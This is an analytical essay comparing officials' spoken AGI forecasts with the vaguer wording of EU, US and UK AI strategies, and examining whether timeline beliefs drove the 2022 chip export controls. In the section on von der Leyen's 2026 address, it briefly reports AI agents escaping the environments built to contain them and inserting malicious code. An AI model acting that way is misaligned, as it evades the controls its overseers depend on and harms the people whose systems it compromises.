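Ursula von der Leyen gave a near date for human-like AI as her own expectation in a speech about the budget. She is president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes its laws and spending. None of the serving officials discussed so far gave such a date. Jake Sullivan came closest in 2024, but he attributed the fast timeline to "some experts". After von der Leyen's speech, campaigners used their right of access to official documents to ask where her date came from. The Commission answered, so we know more about the basis of her claim than about Buchanan's trend lines.

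### One sentence in a budget speech

On May 20, 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current seven-year budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

She was arguing for a more flexible budget. Officials had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and allocated 90% of it from the start, and the arrangements for meeting new needs were worth less than 4%. She gave AI as her first example of something they hadn't planned for and natural disasters as her second. She wasn't asking for money for AI at that point, though she later listed it among the sectors that a new competitiveness fund would support.

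Her argument against a rigid seven-year budget hardly depends on the exact date. It would have been just as strong if she had said that most experts used to expect such AI around 2050 and that some now expected it by 2030. In her next sentence she called it "simply impossible" to know how far innovation would have gone when the next budget runs out, which fits badly with the confident date just before it. If the Commission's expectation really moved by 24 years in about five years, that is a reason to distrust the new date as well as the old one.

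The capability she named is also less than AGI. Reasoning is only one of the things people do with their minds, and a system can approach human reasoning without reaching it. She didn't say what would count as approaching it. It might be enough for a model to solve most of the logic puzzles a typical adult can solve, or the model might have to argue a legal case nearly as well as a lawyer.

Von der Leyen didn't use the terms AGI or superintelligence in the speech, but some coverage overstated her claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarizes it as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning. Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025) describes it as a statement about superintelligence. Klein's introduction had exaggerated Buchanan's forecast in a similar way.

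Von der Leyen had been more careful three months before the budget speech. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), given in Paris on February 11, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." In May she forecast the same capability for almost the same date. The main difference was that "some expect" had become "we expect", and she didn't explain what had persuaded the Commission. Sullivan made a similar shift, but went only as far as calling near-term AGI a possibility.

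### Where the date came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence. It waited about three months for an answer, according to the Italian news report *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (L'Indipendente, 2025). The Commission said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and an analysis of the scientific literature. It named four people: Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic; Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia; Sam Altman of OpenAI; and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

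El Periódico's *Científicos de todo el mundo acusan a Von der Leyen de exagerar* (2025) describes this literature as, in practice, public statements by executives such as Altman and Huang. If so, the term "scientific literature" is too generous, because a literature review would normally cover papers that present evidence, and this list has three people whose companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The press accounts of the answer don't mention any Commission tests, survey of researchers or estimate of probability. They also don't mention a source for the 2050 date, one of the two dates that her speech contrasts.

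Bengio is an eminent scientist who doesn't run any of the companies involved, so citing him gives the Commission a slightly better basis than its critics suggested. Their later open letter said that von der Leyen had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, and the passage reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a post on a Czech blog, doesn't mention Bengio. But the statement the Commission cited still has to support a date of 2026, and even if it does, one scientist can't represent the whole field. The skeptical survey of researchers that the AI Now Institute cites would have given the Commission a wider range of opinion.

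ICCL also found that at least one link in the Commission's answer had come from ChatGPT, and it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Someone may have used ChatGPT only to look for a source, so L'Indipendente goes too far in treating the link as evidence that the EU writes official texts with chatbots.

The link raises doubt about when staff looked for supporting quotations. If they looked only after ICCL's request, they compiled the list to defend the sentence, and it doesn't show what the speechwriters relied on in May. The Commission's reply doesn't settle this. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said that the Commission has its own GPT tool and that "there is always human oversight".

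### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

ICCL published the letter with 73 signatories on November 10, 2025, and more than 200 people had signed it within a week. The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, carefully examine companies' marketing claims about AI, and seek impartial scientific evidence.

The letter is strongest on the quality of the sources. The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". According to L'Indipendente, they also argued that repeating these claims makes it harder for Commission staff to judge what AI companies tell them, just when the Commission has to regulate those companies. An official who must decide whether a company has described its model accurately is in an awkward position if the Commission president has already publicly repeated its chief executive's forecast.

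The letter makes a weaker case that the forecast was wrong. The signatories called it "inaccurate" as well as unscientific, but the passage on the Czech blog is mostly about the executives' motives, and people with a financial interest in a forecast can still be right. The signatories also object that the claims lack "formal proof", but nobody could supply that for any forecast about technology, including a forecast that progress will be slow.

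The Commission didn't retract the sentence. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying "that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that planning had to stay flexible and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

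The spokesperson denied a stronger claim than the one von der Leyen had made, since she had said "approach", not "reach". The spokesperson's replacement claim was weaker than hers, because progress could easily be faster than people expected in 2020 and still leave AI far short of human reasoning in 2026. So the Commission in effect dropped the date without admitting that its president had stated one.

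The Commission's appeal to scenarios resembles Sullivan's planning assumption, and the rest of the speech partly supports it, because she was arguing for a budget that could cope with surprises. But Sullivan gave his explanation on the day he presented the memorandum, while the Commission gave its explanation six months after the speech, under criticism. Most likely, someone wanted a striking example of rapid change and strengthened the line from the Paris speech. If so, the sentence is weak evidence of any settled view inside the Commission.

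Von der Leyen wasn't the only European politician to talk like this. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, as saying that machines now "surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". His claim is bolder than her forecast because it is about the present, and they write that he gave no evidence for it either.

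### What the Commission's strategies contain

Kris Shrishak, who works for ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, a computer scientist in Dublin, signed the letter. They argue that the same speculation has entered policy documents. Their main example is the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, also from 2025, which states that the next generation of frontier models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence".

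The Commission's written plan names AGI, which von der Leyen didn't do in her budget speech. The American plan of the same year, which Dean Ball drafted, doesn't use the term at all. On which capability to expect, the EU's plan is therefore more explicit than its president's speech, while in the United States officials are more explicit than the plan.

The plan's sentence also suggests a rough date. In Paris, von der Leyen said that companies had released three new generations of models in little more than a year. At that rate, a generation lasts about five months, and the "next generation" would have been due before the end of 2025. But the plan forecasts only a leap towards AGI, which could describe almost any improvement. It also doesn't say whether the forecast comes from the Commission, its scientific advisers or the companies that build the models.

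The Commission's Apply AI Strategy, its 2025 plan for getting organizations to use AI, is more ordinary on this point. Shrishak and Birhane quote its "AI first" policy, under which organizations treat AI as "a potential solution" whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. They object that this imposes AI on people regardless of merit, but in the wording they quote, the Commission asks organizations only to consider AI, not to adopt it. A hospital manager could follow the policy using today's software, without having any opinion about AGI.

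They also connect the speculation to public spending, including about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own generative AI project and a plan to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. They note that data centers already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. These are fair reasons to question the policy, but they don't show that the forecast caused the spending. A government that expected AI to stay at its 2025 level might still want a chatbot for its staff and more data centers.

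### Von der Leyen in the year she had named

In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2026, von der Leyen warned that AI models in development "will allow hacking on a level we never thought possible" and would soon be in the hands of adversaries, Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were telling the EU it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models", meaning models that help build more capable versions of themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

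In 2025, ICCL had to make a formal request and wait three months to learn that von der Leyen's date rested largely on what company heads had said. This time she cited them herself, though without naming them. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she also pointed to cases in which AI agents had escaped the environments built to contain them or inserted malicious code. The executives were now asking for slower work on their own products, which is harder to dismiss as marketing, whatever one thinks of relying on them in general.

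The Commission president said only that the dangerous models would come "soon", but she was more specific about her plans. She said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. She also promised joint work with Canada, Britain and others on testing advanced models, verification, early warning and security.

By then it was 2026, the year the Commission had expected AI to approach human reasoning. Neither Reuters nor Help Net Security reports that she mentioned the earlier forecast. She spoke of "the value that AI has not yet delivered" and of moving AI onto factory floors and hospital wards. Hospitals and factories can be slow to use even a system that reasons very well, so her remarks don't show that the forecast was wrong. Because there was no test for "approach", she could probably have claimed success as easily as her critics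 could have denied it.

### Kyle, his successors and AGI

Peter Kyle ran Britain's technology department until September 2025. Like von der Leyen, he argued that government had to adapt faster, but his evidence was how slowly Parliament had legislated, so his argument didn't depend on a forecast of AI progress. He complained to PoliticsHome that Britain's online safety law had taken five years to pass and that the regulator's guidance would probably take another 18 months. "We can't just have this big bang every seven or eight years," he said of legislation.

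The main British document from his time in office is the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Kyle (2025) says in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* that he commissioned it in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. The government published the plan and its response on January 13, 2025.

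This arrangement makes it harder to compare ministers' remarks with the plan, because any forecast in the plan is Clifford's, and a government can accept an adviser's recommendations without sharing his expectations. For example, an adviser might predict that AI will match most professionals by 2029 and therefore recommend more computing power. Ministers could agree to buy the computers because universities are short of them, without commenting on the prediction. The government's response is better to compare with a minister's remarks, because ministers are answerable for it.

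Kyle presented the plan to the House of Commons the same day. He called AI "the technology set to define our shared future economic and social progress" and said it was no longer confined to science fiction films (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 13th January 2025*, 2025). At the Mansion House in London that September, he described a society "where AI benefits every person and community in the country" (*Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*). City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reports that he also argued Britain could overtake its rivals by using AI to cut red tape and speed up approvals.

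These are large claims about AI's importance, but they don't include a level of ability or a date. The current parliament can last until 2029, and nothing in these remarks shows that Kyle expected AGI before then. A minister who thought AI was roughly as important as the internet and would take twenty years to spread through the economy could have said the same things.

The clearest British statement about AGI came in January 2026, after Liz Kendall had become technology secretary. She was asked in a parliamentary question what steps she was taking to develop safety mechanisms for AGI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the answer from Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in her department. He wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI, but that "the possibility of its development must be taken seriously". He added that more capable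 AI might make existing risks worse and create new ones, and that the country had to be prepared for them.

| | Which capability? | By when? | How likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, February 2025 | AI that approaches human reasoning | Within a year | "Some expect" it |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | The same | 2026 | "We expect" it |
| AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | A leap "towards" AGI | The next generation of models | "Expected", without saying by whom |
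| Commission spokesperson, November 2025 | No level of ability | None | No estimate |
| Narayan, January 2026 | AGI | None | A "possibility" |

Narayan's answer is a planning assumption like Sullivan's, but slightly weaker, because he gave no year and didn't call the possibility "distinct". His answer and the Commission's plan both show that a government can use the term AGI in a formal text without committing to a date.

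Narayan's answer is much easier to justify than von der Leyen's sentence. To say "we expect this to happen already next year", the Commission needed evidence that pointed to one year over the others, and ICCL could ask to see it. Narayan needed to show only that informed people disagree about AGI and that some of them think it could happen. If ICCL made the same request about his answer, the department could support it with almost any collection of experts' opinions, including those of the four on the Commission's list.

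## Why documents say less than officials do

The table puts the four questions to the five cases. Britain has its own row because its record differs from the EU's.

| Case | Which capability? | By when? | How likely? | What action follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Biden's directives | Spoken: something like AGI. Written: "more powerful and general-purpose" AI | Spoken: by January 2029. Written: "near future" | Spoken: "quite likely". Written: "may" | Spoken: get ready. Written: tests, reports and deadlines |
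| Sullivan and NSM-25 | Spoken: transformative AI. Written: "more powerful and general-purpose" AI | Spoken: perhaps by 2027–2030. Written: "near future" | Spoken: "a distinct possibility". Written: "may" | Spoken: prepare for every scenario. Written: tasks for agencies |
| Ball and the Action Plan | Spoken: a "Cognitive Boeing 737". Written: the most powerful systems | Spoken: 2027–2030. Written: "near future" | Spoken: "high conviction". Written: "may" | Spoken: have guidance ready for when AI gets scary. Written: over 90 recommendations |
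| Trump's officials and the "super intelligence" documents | Spoken: no take-off to AGI so far (Sacks). Written: AI in general, or frontier models | Spoken: none. Written: none | Spoken: take-off forecasts were "wrong". Written: no estimate | Spoken: stay ahead of China. Written: voluntary audits and a report |
| Von der Leyen and the AI Continent Action Plan | Spoken: AI that approaches human reasoning. Written: a leap "towards" AGI | Spoken: 2026. Written: the next generation of models | Spoken: "we expect". Written: "expected" | Spoken: a flexible budget. Written: more data centers |
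| Kyle and Narayan's written answer | Spoken: AI that will define the economy. Written: AGI | Spoken: none. Written: none | Spoken: no estimate. Written: a "possibility" | Spoken: legislate faster. Written: be prepared |

In the first three rows, officials are more definite than the documents about the capability, the date and the odds, but the documents are more definite about what to do. A good explanation has to account for the last column as well as the missing dates, and for Britain and the EU, where the documents name AGI but the speeches don't.

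### Many agencies have to agree

When many people must approve a text, they tend to settle on words that each can accept for a different reason. In March 1951, the board that approved American intelligence estimates concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department planner asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The planner was jolted because he had thought the phrase meant an attack was much less likely.

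Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant. One said about 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. They had all worked on the same sentence and thought they agreed. A follow-up estimate repeated the phrase anyway, and the attack never happened.

Reviewers of NSM-25 could easily have had the same conversation. One might have read "near future" as two years and another as ten, and both would have approved the phrase.

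Kent tried to fix the problem with a chart. "Probable" and synonyms such as "likely" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. "Possible", "may" and "might" would mean only that something was neither certain nor impossible, and that the writer couldn't give odds. He wanted to ban phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which hint at odds without giving any. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark's survey of intelligence wording, supports his worry. It found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about most other terms.

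Biden's White House didn't have to follow Kent's chart, but the chart helps interpret the "How likely?" column. On Kent's scale, Buchanan's "quite likely" is roughly 63% to 87%. The "may" in NSM-25 gives no estimate of likelihood, so it shouldn't be read as a lower estimate than Buchanan's. Sullivan's "distinct possibility" is one of the phrases Kent objected to, and it has the fault he described.

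The need for agreement doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If it did, texts that fewer people could block would be more explicit. The Foundation for American Innovation's comment fits that pattern, since it needed no clearance and gave dates for AGI. Ball's plan doesn't fit well, because it is about as vague on AI's abilities as NSM-25, even though most agencies could object only to their own parts of it. The European Commission's plan doesn't fit either, since it names AGI even though the Commission has many departments to satisfy.

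### Lawyers, journalists and the life of a document

Ball told Statecraft that he expected some journalists to attack the Action Plan for worrying too much about risks, and others for worrying too little or about the wrong ones. He added that everyone in the Trump White House still reads the New York Times. A drafter in that position has little reason to write "AGI may arrive by 2029", because any critic could use the sentence against the document and no agency needs it. The reaction to von der Leyen's budget speech shows the risk of giving a date.

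Fear of the courts explains much less. Biden's 2023 order is more explicit about the danger of losing control of AI than Trump's plan, which binds nobody. If drafters were vague mainly because they feared the courts, the order would be vaguer than the plan, since judges are more likely to examine an order.

A forecast could also embarrass the government if it proved wrong while the document was still in force. But Biden's 2023 order lasted less than 15 months, and NSM-25 less than 20. If both had said that AGI was quite likely by 2029, Trump would have revoked them well before anyone could check.

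### The political cost of saying AGI

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference, a definition quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. Social pressure can lead people to misstate what they believe as well as what they want.

The best evidence for this kind of pressure comes from Ball, who described a narrow range of acceptable opinion inside the administration. He also told Statecraft that the White House personnel office asks applicants questions that test whether they can work out what position the president would take on an issue they have never discussed with him. People chosen partly for that skill may leave out an awkward term without being told to.

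Leaving out AGI doesn't misstate anything, so it isn't quite falsification. The plan's promise that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it comes closer, since Ball's own remarks about drivers are hard to reconcile with it. But Sacks, whose name is on the introduction, may well have meant it, even if it was a concession for other officials. When the head of Anthropic predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, Sacks called this "headline-grabbing", according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

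Kuran's theory also offers a way to test whether many American officials have been hiding short timelines. People who have been hiding an opinion can start to express it very quickly once they see that others share it. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, in a review of Kuran's book, singles out its analysis of one such case, the abrupt collapse of Communist regimes in Eastern Europe. If many American officials had been hiding short timelines, we might have expected them to speak up in 2026, when heads of leading laboratories were calling for a slowdown and the president was promoting "super intelligence". But his officials still didn't give dates for AGI. They may still have felt pressure to keep quiet, because Trump also called warnings of AI doom a hoax. Even so, there is little sign that many officials were hiding short timelines.

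Political risk explains less elsewhere. Sullivan told a military audience in 2024 that dramatic progress in AI might come within the decade, so the subject wasn't taboo in Biden's White House. British and EU officials used the term "AGI" in writing.

### Classified annexes and foreign readers

Government documents that discuss AGI explicitly, such as contingency plans, may exist but be classified. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that officials have carried out some of the plan's military items in classified settings. He told Statecraft that officials also classify discussions to exclude people, since some agencies lack the secure facilities needed to take part.

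Secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing forecasts, though. Buchanan and Sullivan both discussed near-term AGI on podcasts, which they couldn't have done if their expectations had been classified.

In future, secrecy may leave the public with even less written evidence of how capable the government thinks AI is. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity that sets up voluntary testing of new models 30 days before release. Ball expects intelligence agencies to do most of the testing and to classify most of the details. He worries that officials will use standards nobody can disclose to test models the public doesn't know exist.

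None of the officials in the five cases said that drafters avoid the term "AGI" because China reads American strategies, and leaving it out for that reason wouldn't achieve much. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, claims that Washington's AGI strategy is based on a decisive race with Beijing and cites the Action Plan as the expression of that strategy, though the plan never mentions AGI. If an American commentator can read AGI into the plan, a Chinese analyst can too. Drafters who wanted to hide a race would also have avoided titles and speeches about American dominance.

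### A plan needs no date, but it does need a subject

Sullivan's explanation, that policy can prepare for a possibility without forecasting it, accounts for the last column of the table better than any of these. An agency needs tasks it can carry out. It can't do much with a probability, and it couldn't have worked out what to do in 2025 from a forecast for 2029. Ball told Statecraft that most government strategies stop after saying that AI is important and has some risks. He wanted each objective in the plan to come with two to six things agencies could do immediately, using the money and legal powers they already had.

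But planners still have to name what they are planning for, or their preparations may be inadequate. A Labor Department official told to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels" needs to know whether the range includes software that can do most office jobs.

NSM-25 and the Action Plan could have named AGI as a possibility without forecasting anything, as Narayan did in the British Parliament. So the planning assumption explains quite well why they give no dates or odds, but not why they don't name AGI.

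### Whose view was it?

The simplest explanation is that many people in government didn't share the speaker's view. In August 2025, Ball was confident that companies would build his cognitive airliner by 2030, while Krishnan was posting that near-term AGI had been disproven. No single statement about timing could have represented both. In Biden's White House, Sullivan heard predictions ranging from imminent breakthroughs to a stall, and he declined to choose among them.

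Officials disagreed about more than AGI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports a clash between Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. By June 2026 Sacks had left for the president's science council and Krishnan was about to leave, so officials in 2026 may not share the views of those in office when the plan came out.

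Even a published strategy represents the government only loosely. The Action Plan made exporting American AI a major goal, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Ball says the controls came with about 90 minutes' notice and confirmed foreign partners' fears. We should be as careful about inferring the government's beliefs from the plan as from Buchanan's interview.

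Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, explains the doubters differently. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), he says many people who worried about AGI used to think it was dangerous to raise it with Washington because this might speed up the race. As a result, he thinks, many officials don't know that AGI could arrive soon, or don't take the idea seriously. If he's right, some drafters left AGI out because they didn't expect it soon, not to hide their views. But ignorance can't explain why senior officials in Biden's White House were silent, since Buchanan said the laboratories had been telling him to prepare for AGI.

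The officials who speak about AGI may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 100 officials leave a government and ten of them expect AGI within four years. If five of those ten and three of the other 90 give interviews about it, the public hears from eight former officials, of whom 63% expect AGI within four years, compared with 10% of the whole group.

Something like this probably happened with Buchanan's call to Klein. An official who considered AI one technology among many would have had no reason to call with a warning, and Klein would have had less reason to build an episode around that official's views. Skeptics such as Sacks and Krishnan speak up too, at least while in office and when it helps the administration's case. To measure the effect, someone would have to question all the officials who worked on a document, including those who never give interviews.

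### New jobs and old reputations

Former officials may also exaggerate. Predicting near-term AGI makes a person sound far-sighted and can be useful to a new employer. If officials made these predictions because of their new jobs, their statements should have become bolder around the time they changed jobs.

| Person | Government post | Statement | Later work | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
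| Buchanan | White House, 2021–2025 | Interview, March 4, 2025 | Advising Anthropic by May 30, 2025 | Not known |
| Sullivan | White House, 2021–2025 | Speech, October 2024; interview, August 2025 | Harvard professorship | The speech |
| Ball | White House, 2025 | Forecast, August 2025; account of the drafting, June 2026 | OpenAI, from 2026 | The forecast; the account came as he was joining |
| Beall | Pentagon | Speech, published May 31, 2025 | Advocacy | The speech was itself advocacy |
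| Baker | Pentagon, 2015–2025 | Interview, May 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Both at about the same time |

Buchanan's case is the most delicate, because Klein stressed in their interview that Buchanan didn't work for an AI company. Less than three months later, Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that Buchanan was advising Anthropic on safety and other issues. Albergotti doesn't give a start date, so it is unclear whether the work began before the interview. Buchanan is also a professor at Johns Hopkins.

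Critics have also questioned Buchanan's independence in government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses released records to show that Georgetown University kept paying his salary while he worked for the White House, which reimbursed the university. His research center at Georgetown got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

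Some evidence suggests that Buchanan already agreed. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he points to an article he published in the summer of 2020, which argued that the United States should focus on computing power instead of data. Anthropic first raised money in 2021, so he can't have adopted this view to please it. But the argument is about what drives AI progress, and it doesn't show when he began to expect something like AGI.

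Ball forecast a cognitive airliner about ten months before he announced his move to OpenAI. His account of writing for future readers came with the move, so the new job gives more reason to doubt that account than to doubt the forecast. He says he'll keep the freedom to write publicly about AI policy.

In the speech where Beall said there were "perhaps" three years left before a decisive moment, he also asked for tighter export controls, a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and a treaty with China. A short deadline helps him get attention for these proposals, though it may still be right. James Baker, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank for a decade, spoke of "a tight time window to adapt" as he joined Anthropic, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon's think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). His phrase sounds urgent, but it doesn't specify a capability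 or a date.

Working at an AI company isn't good evidence that an official believes in AGI, because companies also hire former officials for their contacts. Anthropic had hired two other Biden aides, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, by May 2025, and Trump's staff complained about it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reports that in October the company's head publicly listed its hiring of senior former Trump officials among the ways it agreed with the administration. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reports that in February 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff from Trump's first term, to its board. OpenAI added Paul Christiano, an adviser to the government's AI testing center who had once worked for OpenAI, to its board in September 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its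 board* (2026)). The comparison between speech and documents doesn't use anything these four people said.

It is harder to test whether reputation influences what former officials say than whether employment does, because they all have a reputation to protect. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" of staying several generations ahead in chips and AI. Buchanan helped design the chip controls that put much of it into practice. Those controls look wiser if AGI arrives during the extra years of lead they provided. Sullivan has this incentive too, but he still refuses to say that AGI is likely by 2030. Von der Leyen gave the nearest date of anyone in the table while she was still in office, and her more obvious motive was wanting a flexible budget.

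People can remember predicting more than they did, even when they don't mean to mislead. Sullivan's earlier record supports his later account best, since his October 2024 speech closely matches what he said the following August. Buchanan's 2020 article supports his general outlook but not his timeline. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that AI had developed roughly as he expected and that he had publicly predicted much of it. He also admitted that the popularity of coding agents surprised him and that he had wrongly expected DeepSeek to stop releasing its best model openly by early 2026. Despite this candor, his description of the plan's emergency clause is stronger than the clause itself.

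### How the explanations rank

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Judged by the evidence behind each, rather than by how plausible it sounds, they rank roughly like this:

1. Officials disagreed about timing. Their own statements show it in both American administrations, and the need for joint approval made the disagreement matter.
2. A plan doesn't need a date or odds. Sullivan said much the same when NSM-25 came out, though it doesn't explain why the capability is missing too.
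3. Naming AGI had a political cost. Ball's testimony makes this fairly convincing for the Trump White House in 2025, but there's little evidence of it elsewhere.
4. Convinced officials were likelier to speak. This almost certainly widened the gap, but nobody can say by how much.
5. Drafters feared scrutiny. The reaction to von der Leyen shows that they had reason to fear the press, but the binding texts aren't vaguer than the others.
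6. Speakers exaggerated or misremembered. Their incentives are real, but earlier statements support much of what Sullivan and Ball later said.
7. The explicit part is classified. This is possible for contingency plans and unlikely for the forecasts.
8. Drafters were hiding their expectations from rivals. There is almost no direct evidence for this.

The first and third explanations are the hardest to separate without records. If an early draft of the Action Plan mentioned AGI and a White House office asked Ball to remove it, that would suggest that political concerns explain the omission. If the office objected that the forecast was wrong, that would suggest disagreement instead. If no draft ever contained the term, we would have to look at what Ball wrote before he joined the government, including his notes of February 2025 and a letter he has mentioned writing to himself.

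For NSM-25, the equivalent records are the agencies' comments and the classified annex. Classification would be a much more likely explanation for why the document says less than officials do if the annex named AGI and assigned someone to prepare for it, but would be nearly ruled out if the annex dealt only with Chinese and Russian uses of today's AI.

Some of these records may take years to appear. The public can start requesting papers from Biden's White House in January 2030, five years after he left office, and officials can withhold classified ones for longer. The CIA released Kent's essay in 1993, about 30 years after he wrote it. But the Irish campaigners needed only three months to learn where von der Leyen's date supposedly came from.

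The comments may also be less than candid. Ball told Statecraft that freedom-of-information law strongly affects what federal employees say and don't say, because every email is a record. A reviewer who thought AGI was nonsense, or too embarrassing to mention, might have written only "out of scope" and given the real reason in conversation. Researchers would therefore need to interview the reviewers as well, preferably soon, before their memories change further.

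## Whether beliefs about timing changed policy

Officials can act on a forecast even if they leave it out of a document. If some of Biden's advisers thought AGI was close, their belief may show in what the government did, especially in measures that cost American companies money or annoyed allies. Limits on chip exports did both. The Trump administration's 2026 response to a new model's hacking abilities is a useful comparison, because senior officials changed course within a few months and we know roughly why.

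### Three tests and four rival explanations

Three questions help to show whether a belief about timing affected a measure:

1. Sequence: did officials hold the belief before they adopted the measure?
2. Terms: does the measure contain anything that makes sense mainly if AGI is near?
3. Change: did policy change when officials' beliefs changed, or when people with different beliefs took over?

A measure can pass all three for unrelated reasons, so we also need to know what the other likely explanations would look like.

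| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Belief that AGI is near | Terms that lose their point if AGI is decades away; tighter policy as timelines shorten |
| Competition with China | Terms aimed at China, with support from people who have no view on AGI |
| Military modernization | Terms about weapons, codes and military users |
| Commercial interest | Changes that follow lobbying or bring in revenue |
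| Reaction to events | Changes within weeks of an incident, whatever anyone had forecast |

A belief about when AGI will arrive was necessary to a policy measure if officials wouldn't have adopted the measure without it. The belief was contributory if it made the measure likelier, earlier or stricter, though other reasons might have been enough. It is undetectable if the public record would look much the same with or without it, though someone may still have held it.

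Beliefs about when AGI will arrive are also distinct from other beliefs about AI. An official may be sure that AI will transform warfare, or that it improves with more computing power, and still have no idea whether AGI is five years away or forty.

### The chip controls of October 2022

American policy had long been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. On September 16, 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said this was no longer enough, and that for advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, calls the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

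Three weeks later the Commerce Department acted on it with new export controls, which stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The controls also limited China's ability to build supercomputers and make its own advanced chips. They covered foreign factories too, because all high-end chips have some connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*.

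The people behind the controls had been convinced for some time that AI was important. Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became sure that computing power mattered between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws. He and a few like-minded colleagues joined the White House in 2021 and spent two years getting the controls through. ChatGPT came out the month after the controls, so they weren't a response to the public excitement about it.

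Dean Ball told Statecraft that White House staff heavily influenced Biden's chip controls. Ball heard this secondhand, but Buchanan's account supports it. Buchanan said Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" while most of the government was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. So a few people's beliefs about AI had an unusually good chance of becoming policy.

But the beliefs behind the controls were about where AI was heading, not when AGI would arrive. Buchanan said the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking before even considering very powerful AI. In his speech, Sullivan likewise talked about military modernization, scientific discovery and the technologies that would matter most "over the coming decade", and didn't mention AGI.

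The terms are harder to interpret, because controls like these are more valuable if AGI is near. Suppose the controls set China back five years but also push it to build a chip industry that closes the gap within ten. America would still be ahead if AGI arrived in four years, but if it took twenty, China would have caught up and American companies would have lost a large market for little in return.

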